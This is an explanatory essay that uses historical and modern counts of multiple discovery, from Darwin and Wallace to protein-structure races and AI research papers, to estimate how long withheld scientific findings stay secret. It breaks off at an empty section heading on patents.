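# Simultaneous scientific discovery as a base rate for how long secrets hold

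## What does simultaneous discovery have to do with keeping secrets?

Simultaneous discovery, also called multiple discovery, is when two or more people find the same scientific result without learning it from one another. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each devised calculus. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone at nearly the same time. Sociologists have collected such cases for about a century, mostly to argue over how much science depends on individual genius. The cases are also relevant to secrecy, because governments, companies and researchers sometimes withhold findings they think are valuable or dangerous, and withholding a finding stops working once someone else makes the same discovery.

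The best-known case is the theory of evolution by natural selection. Charles Darwin wrote a sketch of the theory in 1842 and expanded it in 1844, but published neither version. In June 1858 he received a manuscript containing the same theory from Alfred Russel Wallace, a younger naturalist then in the East Indies. Darwin wrote to the geologist Charles Lyell on 18 June that he "never saw a more striking coincidence" and that his own originality would be "smashed". About two weeks later, Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker presented both men's texts to the Linnean Society of London.

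If Darwin had never made his theory public, people would very probably still have learned of natural selection at about the time they did, because Wallace also had the theory and had asked Darwin to pass his manuscript to Lyell if Darwin thought it important enough. Darwin's silence would have kept the idea from the public for about sixteen years, counting from his 1842 sketch.

The case is an imperfect example of a secret, because Darwin was slow to publish while he wrote a long book on the subject, rather than secretive. He told Lyell in a second letter, on 25 June, that Hooker had read the 1844 essay years before and that the American botanist Asa Gray had a summary. Wallace knew from their correspondence that Darwin was preparing a large work on species, but not what it would conclude, and Darwin did not believe that Wallace had got the idea from his letters. This is also a single case,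 famous because a second discoverer turned up, so it cannot show how often that happens. Anyone with a secret to keep would also need to know about the cases in which no second discoverer appeared.

### Multiples, singletons and withheld findings

The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, used the term "multiples" for discoveries that two or more people or teams make independently. These are usually called simultaneous discoveries, but Merton also counted cases in which a scientist unknowingly repeats what somebody else found years earlier, and those cases are more interesting for the study of secrets.

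How alike two discoveries must be to count as the same is partly a matter of judgment. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, look for what they call functional equivalence, where independent papers build on the same idea to address similar problems. One of their examples is the 1930s work of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Church used a formal notation called the lambda calculus, and Turing used an imaginary machine. A loose standard like this suits secrets well, because an outsider who gets the same use out of a different method has, for most purposes, obtained the secret.

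A singleton is a discovery that only one person or team is recorded as having made. But rivals who read a published result usually drop the problem, so a discovery with ten teams close behind it can look the same in the record as a discovery with none. "All scientific discoveries are in principle multiples," Merton wrote in a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on his work. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarizes this view as treating singletons as "merely forestalled multiples".

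A withheld finding is a result that its discoverer deliberately does not publish. Independent rediscovery means that someone else reaches the same result without a leak, theft or copying. Merton's example was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist. Many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. Unlike Darwin and Wallace, those scientists had no living colleague whose letters might have hinted at the results.

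### Four ways a secret ends

In 1949 Harshaw Chemical, an American manufacturer, began research on growing a kind of synthetic crystal that detects radiation. In 1966, after spending more than a million dollars, it grew one 17 inches across, which nobody had done before. Several employees later left and formed or joined a competitor, Bicron, which started up in August 1969 and had its own 17-inch crystal by April 1970.

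The dispute reached the US Supreme Court as *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), and Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion for the Court covers nearly every way a secret can get out. Bicron took eight months, against Harshaw's seventeen years, because of a leak. The lower courts found that the former employees had used secret processes they learned at Harshaw. A leak is any loss of a secret that passes the finding itself to outsiders, including by espionage, defection, theft or carelessness.

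If Bicron's founders had never worked for Harshaw and had grown the crystal through their own research, that would have been independent rediscovery. If they had bought a product and worked out the process from it, that would have been reverse engineering. This works only if the holder sells or shows something that reveals the method, so it can't expose a finding that stays inside the laboratory. The last way a secret can end is voluntary disclosure, in which the holder publishes the finding or patents it. In 1974, getting a patent meant describing the invention in full in return for 17 years of exclusive use.

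Under American trade secret law, an owner could sue over theft or a broken confidence but had no remedy against a competitor who independently invented the same thing or reverse-engineered it. Burger compared this protection to "a sieve". The distinction also matters for forecasting, because the record of multiples is evidence only about independent rediscovery, not about the other ways secrets end. A state with careless clerks may lose its secrets long before even excellent rival scientists rediscover them.

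Some cases fall between the categories. News that something is possible is not a leak in the sense used here, since the finding itself stays secret, but it can make independent rediscovery more likely. Burger pointed out that once an inventor puts a secret invention to public use, competitors know that the problem has a solution and may try harder to find it. The Franck Report (1945), written by scientists on the wartime atomic project for the US Secretary of War, raised the same concern about the atomic bomb. It argued that if the United States did not demonstrate the weapon early, other nations would have to enter the race on guesswork, without definite knowledge that the "thing does work".

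One ending can also bring on another. Darwin admitted to Lyell in a postscript of 26 June 1858 that he would be publishing because he privately knew that Wallace was working on the same subject. Whichever ending comes first also tends to hide how long the others would have taken. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, only to selected organisations. The programme, *Project Glasswing*, was meant to give defenders "a head start". Alex Stamos, a security executive quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, guessed that they had about six months before open-weight models, which anyone can download, caught up. On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model for general use, with safeguards that hand certain cyber and biology requests to a weaker model, according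 to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The initial, stricter restriction lasted two months because Anthropic chose to end it then, so its length does not show how long rivals needed to catch up.

### The share, the gap and the rate

Three numbers describe how common simultaneous discovery is, and they are easy to confuse. The first is the share of discoveries that are multiples. The second is the gap, the time between the first discovery and the next independent one. The third, which a secret-keeper needs, is the rediscovery rate, the chance per unit of time, usually a year, that someone independently rediscovers a finding still unknown to outsiders.

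The three measures can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose scientists in a field make 1,000 discoveries, and each discoverer takes a year to publish. In 30 cases, a second team reaches the same result within that year, on average six months after the first. The share of multiples is then 3 percent, the average gap is six months, and the rediscovery rate is about 3 percent a year. If that rate held steady, about three in four withheld findings would still be secret after ten years, whereas someone who looked only at the gap would expect a withheld finding to stay secret for six months.

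The average gap between a first and second discovery is misleading because it only counts discoveries that were made more than once. It leaves out the 970 that nobody repeated before publication, and all the slow rivals who would have needed five or fifteen years but read the paper instead. Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of research on the question, that once a discovery is public, the people able to make it again are likely to hear of it and turn to something else. A list of famous near-ties will therefore contain mostly short gaps, regardless of how long the same findings would have stayed secret.

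The share has a different fault: it contains no unit of time. If every discoverer in the invented field took two years to publish instead of one, and the number of multiples stayed at 30, the share would still be 3 percent. But the rediscovery rate would fall to about 1.5 percent a year, because rivals would have had twice as long to make the same number of rediscoveries. If everyone published on the day of discovery, multiples would almost vanish from the record, even with many competitors a month behind on every finding. Clancy puts the share at around 2 to 3 percent in several studies of scientific papers, and cautions that this is not the chance that someone would eventually rediscover a lost idea.

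Statisticians would call the rediscovery rate a hazard rate. The rate in a secret's tenth year covers only secrets that have lasted nine years, just as the death rate at a given age covers only people who have lived that long. Clancy notes that the rate could rise over time as researchers fill in the knowledge around a missing result, or fall as they move on to other subjects. It may also differ between findings, because an obviously important result draws more researchers than an obscure one.

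Nobody can observe the rate for a particular secret in advance. A forecaster can instead start from a base rate, which is how often something happens across a class of cases, and then adjust for what is special about this case, as an insurer does with a new driver. For a withheld finding, the class might be all scientific papers, only important papers, or past military secrets, and the choice can change the answer considerably.

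### The argument in steps

Secrecy delays when outsiders obtain a finding, compared with immediate publication. That delay can be much shorter than the time the secret holds. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which American officials and advisers prepared when they were considering what to tell the United Nations, gives an example. It describes a hypothetical nation with the industry, scientists and raw materials to build atomic weapons within five years, and estimates that disclosing certain information might shorten that period "by as much as a year". Withholding the information would therefore have delayed the nation's first bomb by at most about a year, although the nation would have had no bomb for five.

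The idea that rediscovery limits the gains from secrecy has appeared in separate fields. Burger used it in the Harshaw case to answer the fear that trade secrets would hold back progress. Citing Merton among others, he wrote that if an inventor kept a discovery entirely to himself, there was "a high probability that it will be soon independently developed". The Franck Report had applied the same reasoning to the bomb in 1945. It argued that the fundamental facts of nuclear power were common knowledge and that Soviet scientists had the experience to retrace the American steps, so it would be foolish to expect secrecy to protect the country for "more than a few years". For AI research, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes estimating "counterfactual possession", meaning how far attackers and defenders would each have acquired the knowledge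 anyway if nobody had published it. It asks, for instance, whether states that run disinformation campaigns employ researchers who could do the work on text generation themselves.

Here, "secrecy regime" means the rules and practices that a state, company or research community uses to keep findings or capabilities from others.

1. A discovery comes within reach once the knowledge, tools and materials it needs exist and people are working on the problem.
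2. Many people share those prerequisites, so when one of them makes the discovery, others are close behind.
3. A discoverer who stays silent does not stop the others.
4. Somebody among them will therefore reach the withheld finding, at a rate that one can estimate from how often multiples occur.
5. A leak, reverse engineering or voluntary disclosure can end the secret earlier but cannot prolong it.
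6. So the time to independent rediscovery limits the delay that any secrecy regime can buy.

Steps 1 to 4 are empirical. Step 5 is logical, since a secret is over as soon as any one of the four endings happens, and step 6 follows if the others are true. Even then, the limit is statistical, because a rate gives the odds across many secrets, some of which will end within months while others last for decades.

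Merton, whose work Burger cited, was more guarded about step 2 than Burger was. He wrote in 1963 that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many others tried and failed, so they cannot say how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton thought that if the number of researchers falls far enough, a discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He was concerned about funding agencies that give only one grant per problem to avoid duplication. His remark applies equally to step 3, which is about a discoverer who merely says nothing. A government can also restrict who may work on a subject or buy the materials. The Franck Report considered whether the United States could corner the world's uranium, and concluded that it could not count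 on doing so.

Step 4 also assumes that withheld findings resemble the published ones from which the base rate comes. The justices in the Harshaw case had no figures on any of this, and their expectations differed. Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result, but he thought that for some inventors a trade secret, with its unlimited duration, was clearly better than a 17-year patent. That view is hard to reconcile with a high probability of rediscovery soon.

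## What do the historical lists of multiple discoveries show?

*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 multiples. They used the list as evidence that inventions depend more on the state of a culture than on the gifts of individual inventors. Merton traced the main ingredients of this idea to Francis Bacon in the early seventeenth century. He also found that many later writers, including Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein, had come up with it again, which makes the theory of multiples an example of a multiple. Some of those writers had compiled short lists of examples, but Ogburn and Thomas's list was long enough for statistics.

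### Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases

Ogburn and Thomas worked from histories of astronomy, mathematics, chemistry, physics, biology and mechanical invention. They wanted to show that multiple discoveries were common, and did not try to find them all. A typical entry has two names with a year for each, such as Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley for oxygen, both in 1774. The longest entry, for the telescope, has nine rival claimants. If partners who worked together count as one discoverer, about 90 of the entries have two discoverers, 36 have three, and 22 have four or more.

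The list's dates are not fully reliable. It includes Humphry Davy, who was born in 1778, among five people who solved the problem of respiration in 1777. It also dates Lorenz Oken's recognition that the skull consists of modified vertebrae to 1776, but he was born in 1779.

Many entries lack a year for at least one discoverer, give a range of years, include a question mark or name only rival claimants. In the other 88 entries, every named discoverer has a single, unquestioned year. The median gap between the first and second discoveries in these entries is one year, and in 38 of them both discoveries fall in the same year. In another 15, the gap is ten years or more, which raises the mean to about seven years.

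The median is so short partly because of how Ogburn and Thomas dated the discoveries. They dated natural selection to 1858 for both Darwin and Wallace, which gives a gap of zero, although Darwin had written a sketch of the theory sixteen years earlier.

In a few of the 88 entries, the first discoverer kept the finding secret, and these gaps are longer than the median. By the list's dates, Newton had calculus five years before Leibniz and the inverse-square law eighteen years before Edmond Halley. Hennig Brand, a Hamburg alchemist, made phosphorus from urine in 1669 and kept the method secret. Johann Kunckel made it nine years later, and Robert Boyle two years after that. In 1729 Chester Moor Hall, an English barrister, devised a lens that removes most of the coloured fringes from an image. He ordered its two parts from different opticians so that neither would understand the design. John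 Dollond patented such a lens in 1758.

These four gaps, of five, nine, eighteen and twenty-nine years, are better evidence of how long secrets last than the other 84. But they are too few for an estimate, and at least two of the secrets had partly leaked. Kunckel and Boyle had both heard a hint that Brand's raw material came from the human body. By the usual account, Hall's two opticians passed the work to the same lens grinder, who told Dollond about the design. All four cases are also on the list only because someone else eventually got the same result.

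The latest date on the list is 1901, for the Wright brothers' flying machine, but multiples continued after that. An essay by Brian Potter, excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, adds the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented independently in the 1930s, and the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959.

### Merton and Barber's 264 cases

Merton (1961) drew on a larger collection in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, consisting of 264 multiples that he and Elinor Barber had studied. According to later accounts of their work, the collection contained 179 doublets, 51 triplets and 34 cases with four or more discoverers. The discoveries reportedly came within a year of each other in about a fifth of the multiples, and more than ten years apart in about a third.

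Those gaps are much longer than the ones in Ogburn and Thomas's list, where just over half of the 88 dated entries fall within a year and only about a sixth took ten years or more. One possible reason is that general histories of science favour near-simultaneous discoveries, while the letters, notebooks and biographies in which Merton said the facts were easy to find also include forgotten people who had a result decades before anyone wanted it. The typical gap is about a year in Ogburn and Thomas's list and between one and ten years in the other collection, so it depends heavily on who compiled the cases and how.

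Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas, concluding from multiples that even singletons normally have rivals close behind them. He thought singletons were the cases "requiring special explanation", as he put it in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*.

Some of his support for this came from how scientists behave. They keep their early work secret and publish prematurely to establish a claim. When a sample of eminent American scientists described what drove them, rivalry came second to curiosity. As early as 1828, followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon complained that scientists worked in haste and isolation because they were "haunted by the work of a competitor". This is decent evidence that scientists expect to have rivals, but weaker evidence that any particular discovery had one.

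Merton applied the thesis even to geniuses. He argued that if a great scientist's discoveries had stayed unknown, others would eventually have made them all, but it would have taken a whole group of lesser scientists. On this account, a laboratory that employed such a person and published nothing would lose its secrets one at a time, as different outsiders rediscovered them.

The thesis is very hard to refute. If nobody repeats a discovery, defenders of the thesis can always reply that somebody would have done so had the first discoverer kept quiet. Merton made inevitability depend on how many people are working on a problem. He also distinguished between fairly routine problems, which are bound to be solved once a scientist works on them seriously, and basic ones, which may take several attempts to solve at all. The thesis therefore needs an estimate of how many successful attempts an average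 discovery attracts.

### Price's apple tree

The lists don't directly show how common multiple discovery is, because they include only multiple discoveries. Ogburn and Thomas did not record how many discoveries had a single discoverer, and nobody could record the discoveries that no one made. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, found a way to estimate both numbers in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963).

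He imagined a thousand blindfolded men reaching up at random to grab one of a thousand apples on a tree. The apples are the discoveries within reach, and each hand on an apple is a successful attempt at a discovery. Some apples end up with one hand on them, some with two or three, and many with none. When the average is *m* hands per apple, the share of apples with exactly *k* hands is very nearly

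e^(−m) × m^k / k!

which is called the Poisson distribution. Here *m* is 1. The formula gives 37 percent of apples with no hand, 37 percent with one hand and 26 percent with more than one. In other words, people never make 37 percent of the reachable discoveries, make another 37 percent once, and make 26 percent more than once. Of the 63 percent that anyone makes at all, 42 percent are multiples.

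Only the apples reached by two or more hands could appear on a list of multiples. But the proportions within that group depend on *m*, so *m* can be estimated from them. In a Poisson distribution, the number of triplets divided by the number of doublets equals *m*/3. Ogburn and Thomas's 36 triplets and 90 doublets give an *m* of 1.2, and Merton and Barber's 51 and 179 give about 0.85. Both are close to Price's value of 1.

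| Number of discoverers | Ogburn and Thomas | Poisson, *m* = 1 | Merton and Barber | Poisson, *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 90 | 103 | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 36 | 34 | 51 | 61 |
| Four or more | 22 | 11 | 34 | 19 |
| Total | 148 | 148 | 264 | 264 |

The model fits doublets and triplets well, but both lists have about twice as many large multiples as it predicts. With an average of 1, only about one discovery in a million should have nine discoverers, but Ogburn and Thomas list nine claimants for the telescope. Some of those claims are doubtful, but some discoveries also seem to attract far more successful attempts than others.

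### What are the odds for a discoverer who keeps quiet?

The 42 percent figure is the share of discoveries that are multiples. Someone who has just made a discovery and is thinking of withholding it faces a higher chance that someone else has made it too. In Price's picture, each of the other 999 men has a 1 in 1,000 chance of grabbing the same apple. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.999 to the power of 999, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one other man grabs it is about 63 percent.

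The two percentages differ because each multiple has more than one discoverer. Of the thousand men, 368 each reach for an apple alone, and the other 632 share 264 apples, with two or more men to each. A randomly chosen discovery is therefore a multiple 42 percent of the time, while a randomly chosen discoverer shares the discovery 63 percent of the time.

| Average successful attempts (*m*) | No discoverer | One | Two or more | Multiples as a share of discoveries made | Chance that a discoverer has company |
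|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% | 39% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% | 63% |
| 1.4 | 25% | 35% | 41% | 54% | 75% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% | 95% |

The table can account for Merton's caution about numbers, because the average *m* is the number of people trying multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. If *m* is 1 and a funding agency or a government halves the number of people trying, *m* falls to 0.5, and the chance that someone else also makes a given discovery falls from 63 to 39 percent.

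The table also suggests that discoveries are not inevitable. Doublets outnumber triplets by 2.5 to 1 in Ogburn and Thomas's list and by 3.5 to 1 in Merton and Barber's. If people made 95 percent of the discoveries within reach, *m* would be about 3, and triplets would be as common as doublets.

These percentages don't measure timing, so a 63 percent chance that someone else makes the same discovery could mean that they make it next month or in thirty years. The men in Price's model also never find out that someone else has already taken an apple, whereas real scientists can learn of earlier discoveries from journals.

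### Do the models fit for the right reasons?

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Select Publication Abstracts*, summarises two studies in which he tested Price's idea. In the first, from 1978, the Poisson distribution accounted for almost all the variation in both lists. He concluded that people miss a large proportion of possible discoveries, so scientific progress is largely a matter of chance. He also thought that the lists might greatly undercount multiples, especially those with few discoverers. If so, the true ratio of triplets to doublets is lower than the recorded one, which means that *m* is also lower and each discovery is further from inevitable.

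For the second study, from 1979, Simonton assembled 579 multiples and data on 789 scientists and inventors to compare three explanations: chance, genius, and the zeitgeist, the theory that a discovery comes when the times are ripe for it. He looked at how multiples were distributed, overall and within disciplines, and at whether eminent scientists took part in more of them or more often made the discovery first. Chance explained the data best, followed by the zeitgeist.

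The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner disagreed in 1983, attributing the pattern to communication. They argued that as news of a discovery spreads, others become less likely to make it again, so researchers are not really blindfolded like the men in Price's analogy. If news keeps most discoveries from being made a second or third time, a discovery kept secret should be made again more often than the lists suggest.

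Simonton replied with six computer simulations, which he published in 1986. All six started from the same random process, to which he added complications, including discoveries of unequal difficulty and news of successes and failures. Every version produced the same distribution of doublets, triplets and so on, but the versions differed in how many discoveries nobody made, which he called "nulltons".

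That result makes it hard to get a base rate from these lists. If different processes can produce the same list, we can't tell from the list which one produced it, and the number of missed discoveries depends on which one it was. Price's 37 percent comes from his assumptions as much as from the data.

A made-up example shows how large the error could be. Suppose half of all reachable discoveries are easy, with an average of 1.9 successful attempts each, and half are hard, with an average of 0.1. The overall average is still 1, but nearly all the multiples will be easy discoveries, so an *m* estimated from the ratio of triplets to doublets will be about 1.9. That estimate implies that 15 percent of discoveries go unmade, when the true figure is 53 percent. The chance that someone else also makes the same discovery would be 85 percent for an easy one and about 10 percent for a hard one. A forecaster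 who used the list to judge a hard secret would therefore greatly overestimate its chance of being found independently.

### When are two discoveries the same?

So far this section has accepted the lists' entries without question. Ogburn and Thomas admitted that their most serious difficulty was that one person's contribution was often more complete than another's. They counted the nebular hypothesis, the idea that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, as a discovery by both Immanuel Kant and Pierre-Simon Laplace, although Laplace's version had more scientific detail. They left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino's contribution in 1571 and William Harvey's in 1616 were too far apart. In general they followed the judgment of the histories of science.

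Two economists later criticized this looseness. Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that many of the supposed multiples were different inventions with the same general name. "Typewriter" and "trolley car", both on Ogburn and Thomas's list, are kinds of machine, and two inventors can each build one without having invented the same thing. Don Patinkin argued in 1983 that a result should count as someone's discovery only if it was the central message of their work, not a passing remark that looks important in hindsight. Either standard would remove many multiples.

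Schmookler's objection matters less for secrets than Patinkin's, because an outsider who builds a different typewriter still has a typewriter. But the history of X-rays shows that someone can come very close to a discovery and get no use from it. Ione's *Multiple Discovery* (1999) describes how Arthur Goodspeed of the University of Pennsylvania and a friend made X-ray pictures about six years before Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery in 1895, and filed them away. William Crookes, who invented the tube that Röntgen was using, noticed that photographic plates near it became fogged, and returned the plates to the manufacturer as defective.

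It seems too generous to count the discovery of X-rays as a multiple, though some writers have argued from such near misses that it was inevitable and should count. If Röntgen had kept quiet, Goodspeed's pictures would have stayed in their file until somebody had a reason to look at them again. Penicillin is similar. Ione notes that others had seen mould kill bacteria some fifty years before Alexander Fleming did in 1928, but only Fleming's work led to antibiotics. A list that counts the earlier observers as discoverers makes rediscovery look easier than it was.

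The gap can also depend on which discoverers are counted. Groups at IBM and the Japanese company NEC usually get the credit for discovering single-wall carbon nanotubes, at nearly the same time in the 1990s. But there is evidence that Russian researchers had reported the discovery in the 1950s. If their work counts, the gap is about forty years.

### How independent were the discoverers?

Ogburn and Thomas noted that rivals or their followers had disputed whether several of the discoveries on the list were independent. Such disputes are hard to settle even while the people involved are alive. When Newton and Leibniz accused each other of plagiarizing the calculus, Newton, as president of the Royal Society, appointed a committee to investigate. He packed it with supporters and secretly wrote large parts of its reports. Historians now generally accept that the two men worked independently.

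Other cases are weaker examples of independent discovery. The list has five discoverers of ether as an anaesthetic: Crawford Long in 1842, and James Robinson, Robert Liston, William Morton and Charles Jackson in 1846. Robinson and Liston, both in London, used ether in December 1846 after hearing about Morton's demonstration in Boston. Morton had consulted Jackson beforehand, and the two men fought for years over whose idea it was. The entry may therefore contain only two independent discoveries, four years apart.

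Conversation can bring a second person to the same problem even when the finding doesn't leak. Sigmund Freud was studying cocaine in 1884 and suspected that it could numb the eye. By his own account, which Merton quotes, he suggested the idea to his friend Leopold Königstein, an eye doctor, before leaving to visit his fiancée. He had also talked about cocaine with another friend, Carl Koller. When Freud returned, Koller had done the decisive experiments. Königstein claimed a share of the credit, so the case could look like a multiple discovery, but both men had discussed cocaine with Freud.

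Defenders of the lists can fairly reply that many cases involved no such contact, and that removing a few doubtful names would leave the general pattern unchanged. But the doubtful names skew the numbers, because people who hear of a discovery tend to follow it quickly. Counting them adds short gaps and large multiples, which both make secrets look less durable, even though a discoverer who told no one would have given them no hints to follow.

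### Discoveries with nobody close behind

Some discoveries seem to have had no near rivals. A common candidate is Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information, published in 1948. The closest earlier work was about twenty years old and lacked his main theorems. Einstein's work is another, since he published several fundamental papers in 1905 alone. Ione reports that defenders of Merton's view say others would have reached Einstein's results too, with more time and more people.

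That reply may be right, but it concedes a lot. If rediscovering a result takes an extra twenty years, its discoverer could have kept it secret for that long. The published record seldom shows how close anyone else was, and testimony from colleagues helps only a little, because they may be too modest or too proud to judge how close they were.

The best historical evidence comes from findings that went unnoticed for a while and so were somewhat like secrets. Gregor Mendel presented his laws of heredity in 1865 and then published them, but almost nobody saw their importance. The next discoverers on Ogburn and Thomas's list are Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, all within a few months of each other in 1900, thirty-five years later. An average rate of rediscovery would have overestimated the chance of rediscovery for almost all of that period and greatly underestimated it at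 the end.

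## How often are researchers beaten to a result today?

The historical lists leave out singletons, so they can't show what share of all discoveries are multiples. Since the 1960s several researchers have tried to count both, by surveying scientists or searching a whole database of results. Such a count includes obscure results that nobody would put on a list of famous multiples. The researcher also has to choose one rule for what counts as the same result and apply it to every case.

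Most of these studies measure how often scientists are scooped, meaning that another team publishes the same result first.

### Hagstrom's survey

In the spring of 1966, 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists answered a survey about scooping by Hagstrom (1974), *Competition in Science*. Of these, 63 percent said they had been scooped at least once in their careers, and 16 percent more than once. These percentages cover whole careers, so they don't give the risk for any one discovery. It is more useful to know that 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to the result they were currently working on. Clancy assumes that respondents were on average halfway through their projects, and doubles that figure to get a risk of about 2.5 percent per project. This is roughly consistent with the career figure, because a scientist with a 2.5 percent risk on each project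 would have a 63 percent chance of being scooped at least once after about 40 projects.

The survey relied on scientists' memories and on their own judgment of whether a rival's result was the same as theirs. Some probably counted papers that were only similar. Others may have dropped a project as soon as a rival published, so it was no longer part of their current research. The survey also counted only scientists who had been beaten to a result. The rivals who matter to someone with a secret are the ones close behind, and a scientist who published first may have had such rivals without ever hearing of them.

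### The Protein Data Bank

The best count so far comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals in the field require authors to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the structure hidden until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later, and releases it after a year if no paper appears. So a team that is beaten after depositing its structure leaves a record even if it never publishes.

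The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these dates to find teams that had finished the same work without seeing each other's results. They counted a race whenever a second team deposited its structure before the first team's became public. In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden did. Irvine's structure became public that June and Leiden's in August. The Leiden team wrote that Irvine's arrangement of the two proteins was "essentially identical with ours".

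Hill and Stein found 1,611 races among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017. About 5 percent of projects were in a race, and 2.9 percent were scooped between deposit and release. In the published version of the paper, the 2.9 percent is the chance that a given project loses a race. Clancy, who used an earlier version, describes it as a share of proteins. The 5 percent is more relevant to someone deciding whether to withhold a result, because it includes the winners.

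Even 5 percent is probably too low for a new discovery, because many of the 67,297 projects were further work on proteins whose structures were already known. A companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein 2025), counted only the first structure released for each protein and excluded the work of large publicly funded consortia, which care less about being first. When a team published one of the remaining structures, there was a 7.7 percent chance that another team had already finished the same one and was waiting to publish. That wait is usually two to six months, so the chance of a second team finishing within a full year would be higher.

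The count also leaves out many rivals. Hill and Stein dropped races that ended less than two weeks apart, because it was unclear who had won. More importantly, they counted only rivals who had already deposited a structure. They found another 1,778 teams that had collected their experimental data but not yet deposited anything when a rival's structure came out, compared with 979 late-stage losers in the same analysis. Even this larger group excludes teams that gave up before depositing a structure, because they don't appear in the archive.

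On the other hand, Hill and Stein treated two proteins as the same if at least half of their amino acid sequence matched, so they may have counted some merely related discoveries as multiples. Structural biologists can also duplicate each other's work unusually easily, because they choose from known proteins, 91 percent of the structures come from the same technique, and each problem has one right answer. Two economists who study the minimum wage, by contrast, can publish quite different papers in the same month.

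Structural biologists think scooping is much more common than it is. Hill and Stein asked them to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project and to estimate the chance of being scooped before publication. Their average estimate was 27 percent, but the actual figure was about 8 percent for comparable projects, in which one of the teams published in a top journal. This result suggests that scientists' fear of rivals is a poor guide to how many rivals they have, though Merton had used that fear to argue that most discoveries have several people close behind them.

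### Counting twins by words and citations

Few other fields have an archive like this, so researchers have looked for signs of simultaneous discovery in the papers themselves. In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) searched 6,456 papers by people interested in evolutionary medicine, the application of evolutionary biology to medicine, for technical words that first appeared in the collection between 2007 and 2011. By Clancy's account, 3,488 new words appeared again in a later year, and 197 of those (5.6 percent) had first appeared in more than one paper in the same year.

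This figure is probably too high, because one author could introduce a word in two papers. The words, which included "chromatin" and "triglyceride", were also new only to evolutionary medicine, so introducing one usually meant borrowing an idea from another field, which is easier than making a discovery. But the method would miss two teams who gave the same idea different names, or who published it in different calendar years, even a month apart. Painter and colleagues looked more closely at five words that had reappeared in every later year. They judged 19 of the 22 papers that introduced these words to be independent, because the papers had no authors in common and did not cite each other. The researchers could still have shared ideas in conversation, for example at a conference.

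*Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) used citations instead. If later authors keep citing the same two papers together inside one set of brackets, the papers probably report the same finding. Bikard found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. Many pairs appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal, which is one way for editors to divide the credit between the two papers.

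Dividing the number of pairs by all 29.3 million papers gives about 0.04 pairs per hundred papers, but most of those papers could never have qualified. Each paper in a pair needed at least five citations, and at least three of the papers citing both had to be available in full. Nobody knows how many papers met these conditions. If one in ten did, there would be about 0.4 pairs per hundred eligible papers, and if one in a hundred did, about 4. The method also misses races in which the winner got nearly all the citations or the loser never published.

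*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2026) presents a newer method that uses a neural network to compare how papers fit into the later literature. If later work builds on two papers in nearly the same way, they are candidates for a simultaneous discovery. Kim and colleagues called such papers "twins" in a 2025 preprint. One team may have known about the other's work, so not every pair of twins is a multiple in Merton's sense.

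### Why are there so few twins in AI research?

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) applies the same method to papers published between 2017 and 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Simultaneous discoveries were about ten times rarer than in physics, with only one confirmed pair on the same topic.

The low count for AI doesn't show that AI researchers have few rivals. The suggested explanation is that they post preprints before peer review, so a team two months behind can cite the first paper, and its own work then looks like a follow-up. If the first team published nothing, its rivals would have no preprint to cite, so the low count is weak evidence that secrets in AI last a long time.

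*ShadowMiner v1* (2026) studied research ideas rather than results. It used software to generate 103 hypotheses, then checked whether papers dated after a fixed cut-off contained the same ones, and found matches for 40 (39 percent). However, some of the matching papers had been public before their official publication dates. Counting only matches on the preprint server arXiv, where the recorded date is when a paper first became public, leaves 27 (26 percent). The share with a match ranged from 17 to 67 percent across topics.

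These percentages are far higher than the ones for proteins, but thinking of a hypothesis takes much less work than establishing a result. Other researchers will probably arrive at a withheld idea sooner than at a withheld working method. The percentages also vary widely between topics, which is a reason not to apply one average to every secret in a field.

### What do patents add?

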